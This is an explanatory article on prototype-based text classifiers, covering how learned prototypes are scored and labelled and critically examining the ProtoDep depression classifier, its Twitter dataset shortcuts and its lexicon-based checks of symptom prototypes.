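# Prototype-based text classifiers: how learned prototypes are checked against expert lexicons and real examples

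## How a prototype-based text classifier works, and why its prototypes need checking

A prototype-based text classifier is a machine-learning program that sorts texts into categories by measuring how closely each text resembles a small set of stored reference points, called prototypes. Researchers have built such classifiers to tell favourable restaurant reviews from unfavourable ones, to identify propaganda in news articles and to look for signs of depression in people's tweets. The work is part of interpretability research, which tries to make the behaviour of neural networks understandable to people. Many interpretability methods explain a decision afterwards, using a separate procedure that approximates what the network did. A prototype classifier provides an explanation along with the decision. For example, it may classify a review as negative because the review lies close to a prototype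 that stands for slow service. But a prototype is a list of numbers, so someone has to check that it does represent slow service before relying on that explanation.

### From a review to a decision

A neural network called an encoder first turns the text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. The encoder in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020), for example, produces 512 numbers per sentence. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Encoders learn from large bodies of text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, although the individual numbers mean nothing to a reader.

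A prototype is a vector (a list of numbers) of the same length as the text vectors, so it sits in the same space as the texts. Training sets its values, as it does the network's other adjustable numbers. Some branches of machine learning instead use "prototype" for the plain average of several embedded examples, which need not look like any one of them, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*.

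To compare an embedding $e$ with a prototype $p$, many text classifiers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

$$\cos(e,p)=\frac{e\cdot p}{\|e\|\,\|p\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the arrows, so only their directions affect the result. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

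Suppose an invented classifier has an encoder that gives only two numbers per text, and two prototypes, "good food" at (1, 0) and "slow service" at (0, 1). The review "Tasty noodles, but we waited an hour" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine between the review and each prototype is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, which is 0.6 for "good food" and 0.8 for "slow service".

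Each prototype also has a class weight for every category, a learned number that fixes how much resemblance to that prototype counts towards that category. Suppose "good food" has a weight of 3.0 for positive and 0 for negative, while "slow service" has 0 for positive and 2.0 for negative. The score of a class $c$ is then the sum, over all prototypes $j$, of weight times similarity:

$$z_c=\sum_j w_{c,j}\,\cos(e,p_j)$$

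The positive score is 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.8, and the negative score is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities of about 55% and 45%, so the classifier labels the review positive.

It does so even though the review is closer to "slow service", because "good food" has a larger weight. This also happens in real models. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) lists the four prototypes that counted most when a classifier judged a sentence praising a restaurant's food and service. The closest of the four had a similarity of 0.90 and a weight of 1.21, so it added 1.10 to the score. Another, an enthusiastic comment about a "hidden gem", had a similarity of only 0.52 but a weight of 8.07, so it added 4.20. Looking only at the nearest prototype would give the wrong explanation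 of why the classifier judged the sentence positive.

Designs differ in how they measure similarity and turn it into class scores. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, measure the straight-line distance $d$ between embedding and prototype and convert it into a similarity, $\exp(-d^2)$, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. They also forbid negative weights, so resemblance to a prototype can only raise a class's score. Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023), in *This Reads Like That*, keep the cosine but learn how much weight to give each dimension of the embedding. This raised accuracy on a set of news articles from 78.67% to 86.13% with one common encoder. Friedrich and colleagues leave out the constant term that most classifiers add to each score, so the scores depend only on the prototypes.

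### From images to text

The prototype layer came from image recognition. Li and colleagues built a handwritten-digit classifier with fifteen prototypes and a decoder, a second network that turned each prototype back into a picture. The classifier got 99.22% of the test digits right, about as many as comparable networks without prototypes, and most of the decoded pictures looked like plausible handwritten digits. But decoders did badly on natural photographs. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) therefore dropped the decoder from their bird species classifier and set each prototype equal to the embedding of a patch from a real training photograph, so that the patch could serve as the prototype's picture.

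Ming and colleagues extended the idea from images to sequences, including restaurant reviews, protein sequences and heartbeat recordings. A small change to an image still gives an image, but language consists of separate words with nothing in between. Friedrich and colleagues note that one therefore cannot simply decode a prototype back into a sentence, so the designer of a text classifier has to find another way to say what a prototype stands for.

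Recent text classifiers still use prototypes and compare them with parts of a sentence, as *ProtoSiTex* (2025) does for texts with several labels. In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) put prototype vectors inside a model that generates text. They report that some of these vectors come to capture nameable concepts, such as "woman", during training.

### How a prototype gets its meaning

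Some prototypes are free vectors that receive a label only after training. In PROTOTEX, a propaganda detector built by Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022), twenty prototypes start from random values, with one reserved for sentences without propaganda. Training moves each prototype towards at least one training sentence and clusters the sentences around the prototypes, without specifying what any cluster should be about. The researchers then rank the training sentences by their distance from each prototype and use the closest ones to explain it. Any name given to a prototype is a guess from those sentences. In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), a commercial language model does the naming, writing a short name and description for each prototype from the contexts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. The paper offers these only as "lightweight, human-readable summaries of surface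 behavior", which seems appropriately cautious.

Other prototypes coincide with a real training text. In ProSeNet, the classifier that Ming and colleagues built, each prototype is replaced every four training rounds with the embedding of the closest training text, so it has an exact wording. They call this step projection. Given the input "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", the explanation cites two prototypes. One is a review about good food and the worst service (similarity 0.69, weight 2.1 for negative), and the other is a complaint that the service is really slow (similarity 0.30, weight 1.1). Multiplying similarity by weight gives contributions of about 1.45 and 0.33. A person can follow this without understanding neural networks, at least when the texts are short, like the reviews of fewer than 25 words that Ming and colleagues used. Hong and colleagues object that the explanations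 become hard to interpret with longer documents. A ten-sentence review may complain about the wait, praise the food and then complain about the waiter, which makes it unclear how another long review resembles it. Their own classifier, ProtoryNet, instead assigns a prototype to each sentence.

A prototype can also start from a named concept. *They Look Like Each Other* (Mahdavinejad, Monadjemi and colleagues, 2024) describes ProtoDep, which is designed to detect depression in Twitter users. Its prototypes start as averages of embedded example sentences for nine symptoms, and training then adjusts them. The danger is that training can change a prototype so much that it no longer represents the symptom it is labelled with.

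### Why an accurate classifier can have wrong labels

Training adjusts a classifier to make its predictions correct, mainly by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is larger the lower the probability the model gives the true category. This calculation doesn't use the prototypes' names. If unhappy diners use the word "but" more than happy ones, a vector that responds to "but" lowers the loss just as well as one that responds to bad service, even though a person would find the second easier to name.

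One prototype in ProSeNet is a review whose writer likes the pizza and then complains about very slow delivery. A reader asked to label it might well write "slow delivery". But in the reviews closest to it, one reviewer praises the service but finds the food bland, another likes the food but wanted to mix dishes, and a third calls the place good but overpriced. All of them turn from praise to complaint, which is how Ming and colleagues read the prototype. The binary classifier that uses this prototype was right about 95.5% of the time, and giving the prototype the wrong label would not have changed that accuracy.

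Li and colleagues found a similar case among their digit prototypes. One prototype decodes to a picture of a 2, but its weights tie it more strongly to 7 and 8 than to 2. They suggest that the three classes share it, since the figure resembles a 7 if its tail is hidden and an 8 if two of its ends are joined. This explanation is reasonable, but "2" is still a poor name for the prototype because it doesn't describe how the classifier uses it.

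Replacing one prototype with another also changes accuracy very little. Friedrich and colleagues took an influential prototype from a classifier of restaurant reviews, a rambling complaint about customer service and safety, and replaced it with the sentence "They offer a bad service." Accuracy was 93.64% before and 93.79% after. The model had nine other prototypes and the researchers retrained the class weights, so the rest of the network could compensate for the change. Since two different prototypes in the same place can give nearly the same accuracy, accuracy cannot show which of them has a sensible meaning.

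Making prototypes more legible does not necessarily make a classifier less accurate. In *Proto-lm*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) trained a classifier of film reviews eleven times, changing how much of the training objective went to correct prediction. The rest went to keeping prototypes near texts of their own class and away from others. Accuracy peaked when prediction had a share of 0.3. Above that, accuracy declined, and so did the quality of the prototypes, judging by those the paper prints for one sample review. In a separate experiment, they varied how many prototypes the training drew towards each text. As that number grew, accuracy rose slightly, but more prototypes shared the same nearest training text, which makes them less useful as explanations. Some pressure towards well-placed prototypes evidently helps prediction, but it does not guarantee that each prototype has a distinct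 meaning.

A deeper problem is that the encoder may place two inputs close together even when a person would see no similarity between them. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this on the bird classifier of Chen and colleagues. They added noise too faint to see, chosen to mislead the comparison, and the network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach. It still named the right species for every altered photograph. In a second experiment, they compressed the training images of half the species. When they later showed the network uncompressed photographs of those species, similarity to the prototypes fell sharply, although a person could hardly see the difference. The prototypes had apparently absorbed traces of the compression that were not apparent in the pictures meant to explain them. Deliberate noise is a harsh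 test, but uneven compression is quite likely when data come from several sources. Both experiments used images, so they do not measure how common the fault is in text. However, text classifiers rely on equally opaque encoders, and Fanconi and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own text classifier.

Das and colleagues nevertheless argue that prototype explanations are faithful by design, because a simple weighted sum connects the prototypes to the prediction. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model computed to reach its decision. They are right about the sum. In the noodle example, the classifier did add 1.8 to one side and 1.6 to the other. But the prototypes in the sum are vectors, and somebody attached the English phrase "slow service" to one of them. The design doesn't guarantee that the phrase describes that vector accurately.

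### Three questions about a prototype

Checking a prototype therefore involves three separate questions. Does it match the concept in its label? Does it resemble real data? Does it affect the decision? Researchers approach the question about the concept with word lists that experts have compiled, and the question about real data by looking up the texts closest to the prototype. For the question about the decision they remove or alter the prototype and see what changes. A good answer to one of these tells us little about the others, as three invented prototypes for restaurant reviews show:

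| Label | Similarity to an expert word list for the label | Similarity to the nearest real review | Weight for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude staff | 0.90 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| Slow delivery | 0.30 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| High prices | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

The "rude staff" prototype started from stiff sentences such as "The personnel lacked courtesy". It matches the word list well, but diners do not write like that, and no actual review is close to it. Its large weight is also misleading. If its similarity to every review lies between 0.30 and 0.35, it adds between 0.60 and 0.70 to every review's negative score, including those of glowing reviews, so it barely helps distinguish between reviews.

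The prototype labelled "slow delivery" coincides with a real review, so it is guaranteed to resemble real data perfectly, and it affects the classifier's decisions. However, the prototype responds to the word "but", so its label is wrong.

The prototype "High prices" has a fitting name and lies close to things customers really write, but its weight is 0.02, so it can add at most 0.02 to any score. Even in the noodle example, where the two classes were only 0.2 apart, it could not have changed the outcome. An explanation that cited it would read well but would not show what determined the decision.

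## A depression classifier whose prototypes stand for nine symptoms

Mahdavinejad and colleagues released their preprint on ProtoDep, a depression classifier for Twitter users, in July 2024. Earlier explainable classifiers for this task mostly pointed to individual posts, but mental health professionals think in terms of symptoms, so the researchers gave ProtoDep symptom prototypes. Each prototype is named after a symptom before training begins. But the training data don't indicate which tweets express which symptom, so a prototype can come to represent something other than the symptom it is named after.

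The names come from the PHQ-9, a questionnaire with nine items, each asking patients about one symptom of depression over the previous two weeks. The plain wording below follows *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which evaluates how well language models find these symptoms in social media posts.

| Symptom | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Depressed mood | Feeling down or hopeless |
| Loss of interest or pleasure | Little interest in doing things, or little enjoyment of them |
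| Sleep disturbance | Sleeping badly, or too much |
| Fatigue | Feeling tired, having little energy |
| Changes in appetite | Eating too little or too much, or a change in weight |
| Guilt or worthlessness | Feeling bad about oneself |
| Difficulty concentrating | Trouble keeping one's mind on things |
| Psychomotor change | Moving or speaking noticeably slowly, or being restless |
| Suicidal thoughts | Thinking of hurting oneself, or that one would be better off dead |

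### How a symptom becomes seven prototypes

A pre-trained encoder turns each tweet into an embedding. To place the symptoms in the same space, Mahdavinejad and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write example sentences about different aspects of each symptom. They embedded these sentences and averaged the embeddings for each symptom to get nine "base prototypes". For sleep disturbance, GPT-4 might have written "I lie awake until four every night" and "I slept fourteen hours and still can't get up". The base prototype would lie between the embeddings of these sentences.

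The researchers then drew seven prototypes for each symptom at random from around its base prototype:

$$p_k^j \sim \mathcal{N}(p_{\text{base}}^j,\sigma^2), \qquad k=1,\dots,7$$

Here $j$ is the symptom, and $\sigma$, which they set to 0.025, controls how much each number in a prototype tends to differ from the corresponding number in the base. This gives 63 symptom prototypes. They sampled the prototypes rather than embedding seven separate sentences because they wanted to vary the number of prototypes between experiments, and GPT-4 would not have produced consistent examples each time. The seven sleep prototypes therefore start as random variations on one average, and none stands for insomnia or oversleeping in particular unless training happens to separate the two.

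GPT-4 may also have mixed symptoms together in its example sentences. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 estimated symptoms from people's writing, explicit signs of low mood and loss of interest strongly influenced its estimates for nearly all the symptoms the writers had not mentioned. If its example sentences about fatigue or appetite also express low mood, the base prototypes will start closer together than expected from the questionnaire's separate items.

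### How training moves the prototypes

ProtoDep assigns every tweet to a symptom during training. It measures the cosine similarity between the tweet's embedding $e_i$ and all 63 prototypes, averages the results for each symptom and picks the symptom with the highest average:

$$s_i=\arg\max_j\ \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7}\cos(e_i,p_k^j)$$

Even a tweet about a football result gets a symptom, because "none of these" is not an option. The language model in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, by contrast, is instructed to answer "unclear" when a post doesn't relate to a symptom. That option would probably apply to most tweets. *A comprehensive empirical analysis on cross-domain semantic enrichment* (2021) describes a collection of tweets from 30 people who had disclosed their depression and 30 who had not. The collection's creators removed neutral tweets and counted a tweet as depressive if either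 of two annotators did. Even so, only 706 of the remaining 8,753 tweets, about 8%, were depressive by this standard. The figure for ProtoDep's data is unknown, but many of the tweets that influence its prototypes may express no symptom.

Two losses move the prototypes towards the tweets. One of them, the Sinkhorn loss, compares the tweets assigned to a symptom with that symptom's seven prototypes. It treats the tweets and the prototypes as two distributions, with equal weight on each prototype. Using a method from optimal transport, it approximates the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, so it falls as the prototypes move to where the tweets are. ProtoDep averages this loss over the nine symptoms.

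The squared-error loss treats each tweet separately. It finds the single prototype $p_{c_i}$ most similar to the tweet, among all 63, and averages the squared distances over the $n$ tweets:

$$L_{\text{mse}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|e_i-p_{c_i}\|^2$$

A simple case shows why one might want both. Suppose the embedding space is a line, with four tweets about sleep at 1, 2, 9 and 10 and two sleep prototypes at 2 and 20. All four tweets are closer to the prototype at 2, so the squared-error loss pulls it towards their average, 5.5, while the other prototype stays at 20. Under the Sinkhorn loss, each prototype must be matched with half the tweets. The closest overall matching pairs 1 and 2 with the first prototype and 9 and 10 with the second, so the prototypes move towards 1.5 and 9.5.

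The losses can also link the same tweet to different symptoms. Suppose "awake at 3am again, exhausted all day" has a similarity of 0.50 to every sleep prototype, 0.75 to one fatigue prototype and 0.40 to the other six. The average is 0.50 for sleep and 0.45 for fatigue, so the Sinkhorn loss treats the tweet as a case of sleep disturbance, but the squared-error loss uses it to move a fatigue prototype.

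Neither loss involves the meaning of the symptoms. The assignments depend on the prototypes' current positions, and the prototypes then move towards the tweets assigned to them. If the sleep prototypes start near a large group of tweets about late-night parties, ProtoDep will count those tweets as sleep disturbance and move the prototypes closer to them, and both losses will fall. Only a good starting position protects against this, which is why Mahdavinejad and colleagues put so much effort into the initial examples.

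### From symptoms to a decision about a person

ProtoDep next combines up to 200 tweets into a single vector for the user. It adds the nine symptom similarities to each tweet's embedding and passes the result through two attention layers, which learn to give some tweets more weight. It then compares the user vector with three prototypes for depressed users and three for non-depressed users. These user prototypes start from random values, and the same kinds of loss adjust them, but the true labels determine which users belong with which prototypes.

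The last layer receives the similarities to the user prototypes along with nine symptom scores, each of which is an average over all the person's tweets. It computes a weighted sum of these inputs for each class and applies the softmax function. The complete training objective adds the cross-entropy loss to the losses for the two kinds of prototype:

$$L=L_{\text{symp}}+L_{\text{user}}+L_{\text{BCE}}$$

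Averaging over all tweets can hide a serious one. If 199 tweets have a similarity of 0.10 to the suicidal-thoughts prototypes and one has a similarity of 0.80, the average is 0.1035. The user vector can preserve more of that tweet's signal, because attention may give the tweet a large weight. But the user vector also contains the full tweet embeddings, which encode topic and style as well. ProtoDep can therefore recognise depressed users by features unrelated to the nine symptoms, and its accuracy could stay high even if the prototypes no longer represented those symptoms.

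### Who counts as depressed in the data

The tweets come from a dataset introduced in *Depression Detection via Harvesting Social Media* (Shen, Jia and colleagues, 2017). ProtoDep uses the version prepared by Han, Mao and Cambria (2022) in *Hierarchical Attention Network for Explainable Depression Detection on Twitter*, whose classifier, HAN, is the strongest baseline. A user counts as depressed if they posted a phrase such as "I've been diagnosed" with depression, and as not depressed if they never posted a tweet containing the string "depress". Han and colleagues produced five datasets, each with 2,159 depressed and 2,049 non-depressed users selected at random. Each dataset has 2,524 users for training and 842 each for validation and testing.

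The dataset has one label per person and no symptom labels. A high score on it shows only that a classifier can separate these two groups, and the selection rule makes this easier. According to *Deep Temporal Modelling of Clinical Depression through Social Media Text* (2022), which uses the same collection, the tweets include the users' self-disclosures, so a program that just searched for "depress" would classify nearly everyone correctly.

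To measure how much their classifier, HAN, gained from such cues, Han and colleagues removed the diagnosis phrases from all tweets, along with words containing "depress", "diagnos", "anxiety", "bipolar" or "disorder". HAN's average F1 on the validation sets fell from 0.973 to 0.928. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged users who are labelled depressed, with recall, the share of users labelled depressed whom the classifier flags.) HAN therefore used the cues, though most of its performance didn't depend on them. Deleting words may still leave revealing sentences behind. In tests of *DepressionAgent* (2026), a system that uses text, sound and video, masking explicit depression words reduced recall from 93.67% to 88.98%, and removing the whole sentences containing them reduced it to 82.65%. Mahdavinejad and colleagues report no comparable test for ProtoDep.

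Dates could provide another shortcut. According to *Deep Temporal Modelling of Clinical Depression through Social Media Text*, the control users' tweets all come from December 2016. The depressed users' tweets span several years. Han and colleagues list the five tweets that HAN weighted most heavily for one depressed user, and one of them reports the death of Freddie Gray after his arrest by Baltimore police in April 2015. Han and colleagues interpret the list as a habit of sharing tragic news. But if this version of the dataset has no control tweets from 2015, a classifier could learn that news from 2015 indicates a depressed user, even with the word "depression" removed.

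The selection rule also makes the two groups more distinct than they would be elsewhere, because no control user calls a film depressing or worries about a depressed friend. By contrast, *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (2025) reports that 27% of the depressed samples in its expert-annotated data contain no depression-related keyword, while some non-depressed samples do contain one. *Author2Vec* (2020) tried to prevent the shortcut in a Reddit dataset by deleting every post that named depression or anxiety.

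Some of the labels are probably also wrong. *Deep Temporal Modelling of Clinical Depression through Social Media Text* checked the disclosures and excluded users whose statements were sarcastic, quoted song lyrics or expressed doubt about the diagnosis. A genuine "I was diagnosed" may still refer to an episode that ended years ago. Some controls may have depression and never mention it, a problem that *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021) raises about similar datasets.

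### How accurately it classifies users

Mahdavinejad and colleagues tested the standard ProtoDep and a variant, ProtoDep-Acc, which learns prototypes with a different set of losses. The variant replaces the Sinkhorn loss with a triplet loss, keeps the squared-error loss and adds an entropy loss. A triplet loss pulls an item towards an example it should resemble and pushes it away from one it should not. The table gives averages over the five test sets.

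| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoDep | 0.934 | 0.954 | 0.944 |
| HAN | 0.975 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| ProtoDep-Acc | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.990 |

For a test set of 842 users, these figures mean roughly 49 mistakes by ProtoDep, 24 by HAN and 9 by ProtoDep-Acc. The researchers describe ProtoDep's performance as near the state of the art, which is fair for F1, but ProtoDep made about twice as many mistakes as HAN. Its F1 also varied more across the five datasets, from 0.919 to 0.987, compared with 0.969 to 0.973 for HAN.

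The baseline figures match those in Han and colleagues' paper, so they probably come from there and not from new runs. Mahdavinejad and colleagues mislabel one of the weaker baselines, attributing the figures for a model by Zogan and colleagues to one by Zhang and colleagues, but this doesn't affect the comparison with HAN.

The nearly equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed users also make all these classifiers look better than they would in practice. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* puts the true rate of depression at about one in ten. If ProtoDep made errors at the same rates among 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, it would correctly flag about 95 people and wrongly flag about 64. Its precision would fall from 93% to about 60%, and could fall further if the shortcuts described above were not available.

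### Different starting points, similar accuracy

GPT-4's sentences were only one possible starting point. Mahdavinejad and colleagues also tried a lexicon of depression-related terms, sorted by PHQ-9 symptom, from Yazdavar, Al-Olimat and colleagues (2017), in *Semi-Supervised Approach to Monitoring Clinical Depressive Symptoms in Social Media*. In one version they sampled the prototypes around the embedded lexicon entries. In another they found the tweet nearest to each lexicon symptom and sampled around that tweet's embedding. They combined each starting point with three sets of losses and report the average F1 on the validation sets:

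| Losses | GPT-4 sentences | Lexicon | Tweets nearest the lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn and squared error (ProtoDep) | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.954 |
| Sinkhorn alone | 0.936 | 0.964 | 0.949 |
| Triplet, squared error and entropy (ProtoDep-Acc) | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.989 |

The researchers call the differences marginal and conclude that a language model can give competitive results where no expert lexicon exists. For ProtoDep-Acc, the starting point made almost no difference. With the standard losses, however, the lexicon beat GPT-4 by 0.022, not much less than the 0.028 gap between ProtoDep and HAN on the test sets. Expert terms may have helped, but the results varied too much between datasets to tell from averages alone.

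This result supports using GPT-4 to write the initial examples, as far as accuracy is concerned, but it is much weaker evidence that the learned prototypes represent the symptoms. All three starting points may have led to sensible symptom prototypes. Alternatively, the rest of the network may have compensated for different prototypes, as it did in the restaurant-review classifier, or relied little on the prototypes, since the user vector offers another way to reach the decision.

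The experiment doesn't include a random starting point, which would have helped to distinguish between these possibilities. All three starting points describe the same nine symptoms, so comparing them cannot show whether the symptoms mattered. Another test would be to start the prototypes from nine irrelevant topics, such as cooking and football. If F1 stayed at 0.990, the initial symptom content would evidently be unnecessary for accuracy. If F1 fell sharply, the symptoms would be contributing something, but one would still have to check whether each prototype kept its own meaning.

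Accuracy seems to depend heavily on other parts of the network, particularly the part that builds the user vector. When Mahdavinejad and colleagues replaced that part's attention mechanism with a single multi-head layer, validation F1 fell from 0.941 to 0.823. Changing the starting point had a far smaller effect. The new mechanism may not be the only cause of the drop, because HAN's F1 on one validation set fell from 0.985 to 0.542 when Han and colleagues used one attention layer instead of two. The most accurate version, ProtoDep-Acc, failed to learn meaningful symptom prototypes according to the researchers' own PRIDE scores.

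### Later work on symptom-based classifiers

*Towards Explainable Depression Detection* (Mahdavinejad, Adibi and colleagues, September 2025) is a conference version of the work and again reports an average F1 of 94% on five datasets. No independent group appears to have replicated the work, although Han, Mao and Cambria have released their datasets and the code for HAN.

ProtoDep's symptom scores are averages, so they ignore how long a symptom lasts, which matters in diagnosis. Kuang, Xie and Yan (2024), in *What Symptoms and How Long?*, developed a prototype network that also estimates duration, and they report that it revealed symptoms missing from survey-based methods. *WPG-MoE* (2026) describes a classifier that screens posts by their similarity to short written templates for the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. The templates remain readable sentences, so a person can check their wording directly,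 whereas ProtoDep's prototypes are vectors that change during training.

*PAT* (2026) presents a depression detector that also ranks symptoms, and checks its explanations by looking for the top-ranked symptoms in the posts of 100 depressed users from each of two datasets. On both datasets, precision fell as the check moved down the ranking. ProtoDep could well have a similar problem, because it scores all nine symptoms whether or not a user's tweets express them.

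## Comparing prototypes with an expert lexicon

After ProtoDep is trained, someone has to check whether its fatigue prototypes still represent fatigue. Mahdavinejad and colleagues did this with a lexicon, a list of words and phrases that people have sorted into named categories. A prototype that has kept its meaning should be closer to the terms in its own category than to those in the other eight.

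### The depression lexicon

The lexicon had already served as an alternative starting point for the prototypes. Yazdavar and colleagues built it to track symptoms in people's tweets over time without labeling tweets by hand. They used the nine PHQ-9 symptoms as categories and worked with a psychologist to collect terms that people with depression were likely to use. Because few people tweet in clinical language, they added slang from Urban Dictionary and synonyms from Big Huge Thesaurus. Experts then refined the list over several rounds. The final version has more than 1,620 entries, about 180 per symptom. Entries for lack of energy include "exhausted", "drained" and "tired". Other entries include "lack of interest" and "cut", which can indicate self-harm.

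Mahdavinejad and colleagues call this lexicon "ground truth", which overstates how well it was checked. The psychologists who helped to build it also vetted it, and Yazdavar and colleagues don't report how often experts agreed on where a term belonged. They do report a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (a measure of agreement that discounts chance, with 1 for perfect agreement), but that is for three undergraduates labelling 10,400 tweets by symptom. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* tested its own lexicon more directly. Two experts in suicidology independently sorted sentences from 50 chat sessions into the lexicon's categories, with a kappa of 0.811. Using another 50 sessions, they rated how well each phrase fitted its category, giving an average of 4.14 out of 5.

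The nine lists are probably not equally good. Yazdavar and colleagues used the listed terms as seeds for a topic model, a program that groups words that occur together, and tested whether it could find each symptom in two weeks of a person's tweets. It found 93% of cases of lost interest, but only 19% of cases of poor concentration and 24% of cases of psychomotor change. Classifiers trained on labelled tweets found 65% to 86% of cases of the last two symptoms. The topic model may account for some of the misses, but a weak match between a prototype and the concentration list would still be hard to interpret.

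Some of the lexicon's categories also differ from the questionnaire's items. PHQ-9 has an item on poor appetite or overeating, while the lexicon's category is "eating disorder", which Yazdavar and colleagues illustrate with a tweet by someone who wants to be "skinny and beautiful". If GPT-4 wrote about skipping meals because food has lost its taste, the appetite prototypes could match this list poorly without having drifted.

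### From word lists to a matrix

The comparison uses the same encoder that embeds the tweets. It embeds the lexicon entries, which gives each symptom's list a position in the space, for example the average of its entries. Mahdavinejad and colleagues then average the seven prototypes for each symptom and compute the cosine similarity between every average and every list:

$$M_{ji}=\cos\left(\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7}p_k^j,\ \ell_i\right)$$

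Here $j$ is the symptom that the prototypes are named after, and $\ell_i$ is the embedded list for symptom $i$. With nine symptoms, the values form a 9 × 9 matrix. The diagonal values, which compare each symptom's prototypes with the list for the same symptom, measure lexicon alignment.

Mahdavinejad and colleagues concentrate on the diagonal, where they describe the values as high and conclude that the prototypes match clinically relevant vocabulary. They also note that two symptoms, loss of interest and feeling down, show heightened similarity to the others. They suspect that GPT-4's example sentences caused this, because the initial symptoms had a similar pattern. That is plausible, but the tweets could also have made the prototypes more similar, since people who can't sleep or eat often mention feeling low too. The lists for the two mood symptoms may also contain general words for unhappiness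 that fit any of the nine symptoms.

Averaging the seven prototypes can hide a bad one. Suppose six fatigue prototypes are nearly identical and each has a cosine of 0.70 with the fatigue list, while the seventh has ended up among tweets about motorway traffic, at right angles to the other six and with a cosine of 0.10. If all seven vectors have the same length, the cosine between their average and the list is

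$$\frac{6\times0.70+0.10}{\sqrt{6^2+1^2}}\approx0.71$$

The stray prototype leaves the score slightly above 0.70. The classifier still uses that prototype to score every tweet, so comparing all 63 prototypes with the lists would be safer than comparing nine averages.

### A high diagonal with the wrong match

A high diagonal value, even if correct, doesn't show that a prototype matches its own list best. The table below shows three rows and three columns of an invented matrix.

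| Prototype | Sleep terms | Fatigue terms | Low-mood terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Fatigue | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Low mood | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The fatigue prototype is more similar to the sleep terms (0.60) than to the fatigue terms (0.58), so someone naming it from the lexicon without knowing its label would call it "sleep". This mismatch isn't visible from the diagonal values alone (0.66, 0.58 and 0.63), which make all three prototypes look fine.

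When the values in each row are ranked, fatigue terms come second in the fatigue row, whereas the other two prototypes match their own terms best. If the prototypes in the full matrix were unrelated to their labels, each would have a one-in-nine chance of matching its own list best, so about one row would be correct by luck. A lead of only 0.02 could disappear if the experts had left out a few entries. Repeatedly removing a random tenth of the lexicon and recomputing the ranks would test this.

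A shuffled-lexicon test checks whether the whole set of labels fits better than chance. Nine prototypes can be paired with nine lists in 9! = 362,880 ways, few enough for a computer to try them all and add up the nine similarities for each. If the true pairing has the highest total, the chance that a random pairing does equally well is 1 in 362,880. The three-symptom example has only six pairings. The true one has the highest total, 1.87, and the next highest, which swaps sleep and fatigue, has 1.75. The labels therefore pass the test as a set even though the fatigue prototype is more similar to the sleep terms than to the fatigue terms, so the test can't replace the row ranks.

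One can also shuffle the entries across the lists, so that each list becomes a random mix of depression terms of the same length as before. If the fatigue prototype has a similarity of 0.55 to these mixes, only 0.03 of its 0.58 similarity to the fatigue list is specific to fatigue, and the rest reflects depression vocabulary in general.

The lexicon itself could cause a wrong match. Yazdavar and colleagues mention a tweet whose writer needs to sleep and is always tired, which one person might file under lack of energy and another under sleep. One could measure how far the lists overlap by splitting the fatigue list at random and comparing one half with the other half and with the eight remaining lists. If that half is closer to the sleep list than to the other fatigue terms, a prototype can't be blamed for confusing fatigue with sleep. Mahdavinejad and colleagues report none of these controls,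 though all of them require only vectors that the researchers already had.

### The circularity objection

The most serious objection is that the setup largely determined the result in advance. The prototypes began as GPT-4's descriptions of nine symptoms, the lexicon covers the same nine symptoms, and one encoder embeds both. Any decent encoder should place a text about exhaustion close to a list of words for exhaustion. The diagonal could therefore have been high before ProtoDep was trained on any tweets.

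The published settings allow a rough estimate of how close the averaged prototypes were to GPT-4's descriptions at the start. Averaging seven samples reduces the random noise in each number from a standard deviation of 0.025 to 0.025/√7, or about 0.0094. The encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, ordinarily produces 768 numbers per text, so the total length of the remaining noise is about 0.0094 × √768 ≈ 0.26. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to any given vector. For a base prototype of length 1, the cosine between the base and the average of its seven samples is then

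$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.26^2}}\approx0.97$$

The base prototype is an average of several embeddings, so its length is below 1 if each embedding has length 1. If its length were 0.7, its cosine similarity to the averaged prototype would be about 0.94. A single sample is less similar to the base, with a cosine of about 0.82 when the base has length 1, but the lexicon check uses the averaged prototypes, which start as near copies of GPT-4's descriptions. If the base fatigue prototype had a similarity of 0.70 to the fatigue list, the averaged prototype would have a similarity of about 0.68 before training.

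The 1-in-362,880 odds also rule out only random labeling, which nobody used. The main competing explanation is that GPT-4 and the psychologists agreed about how people express fatigue, and training barely moved the prototypes.

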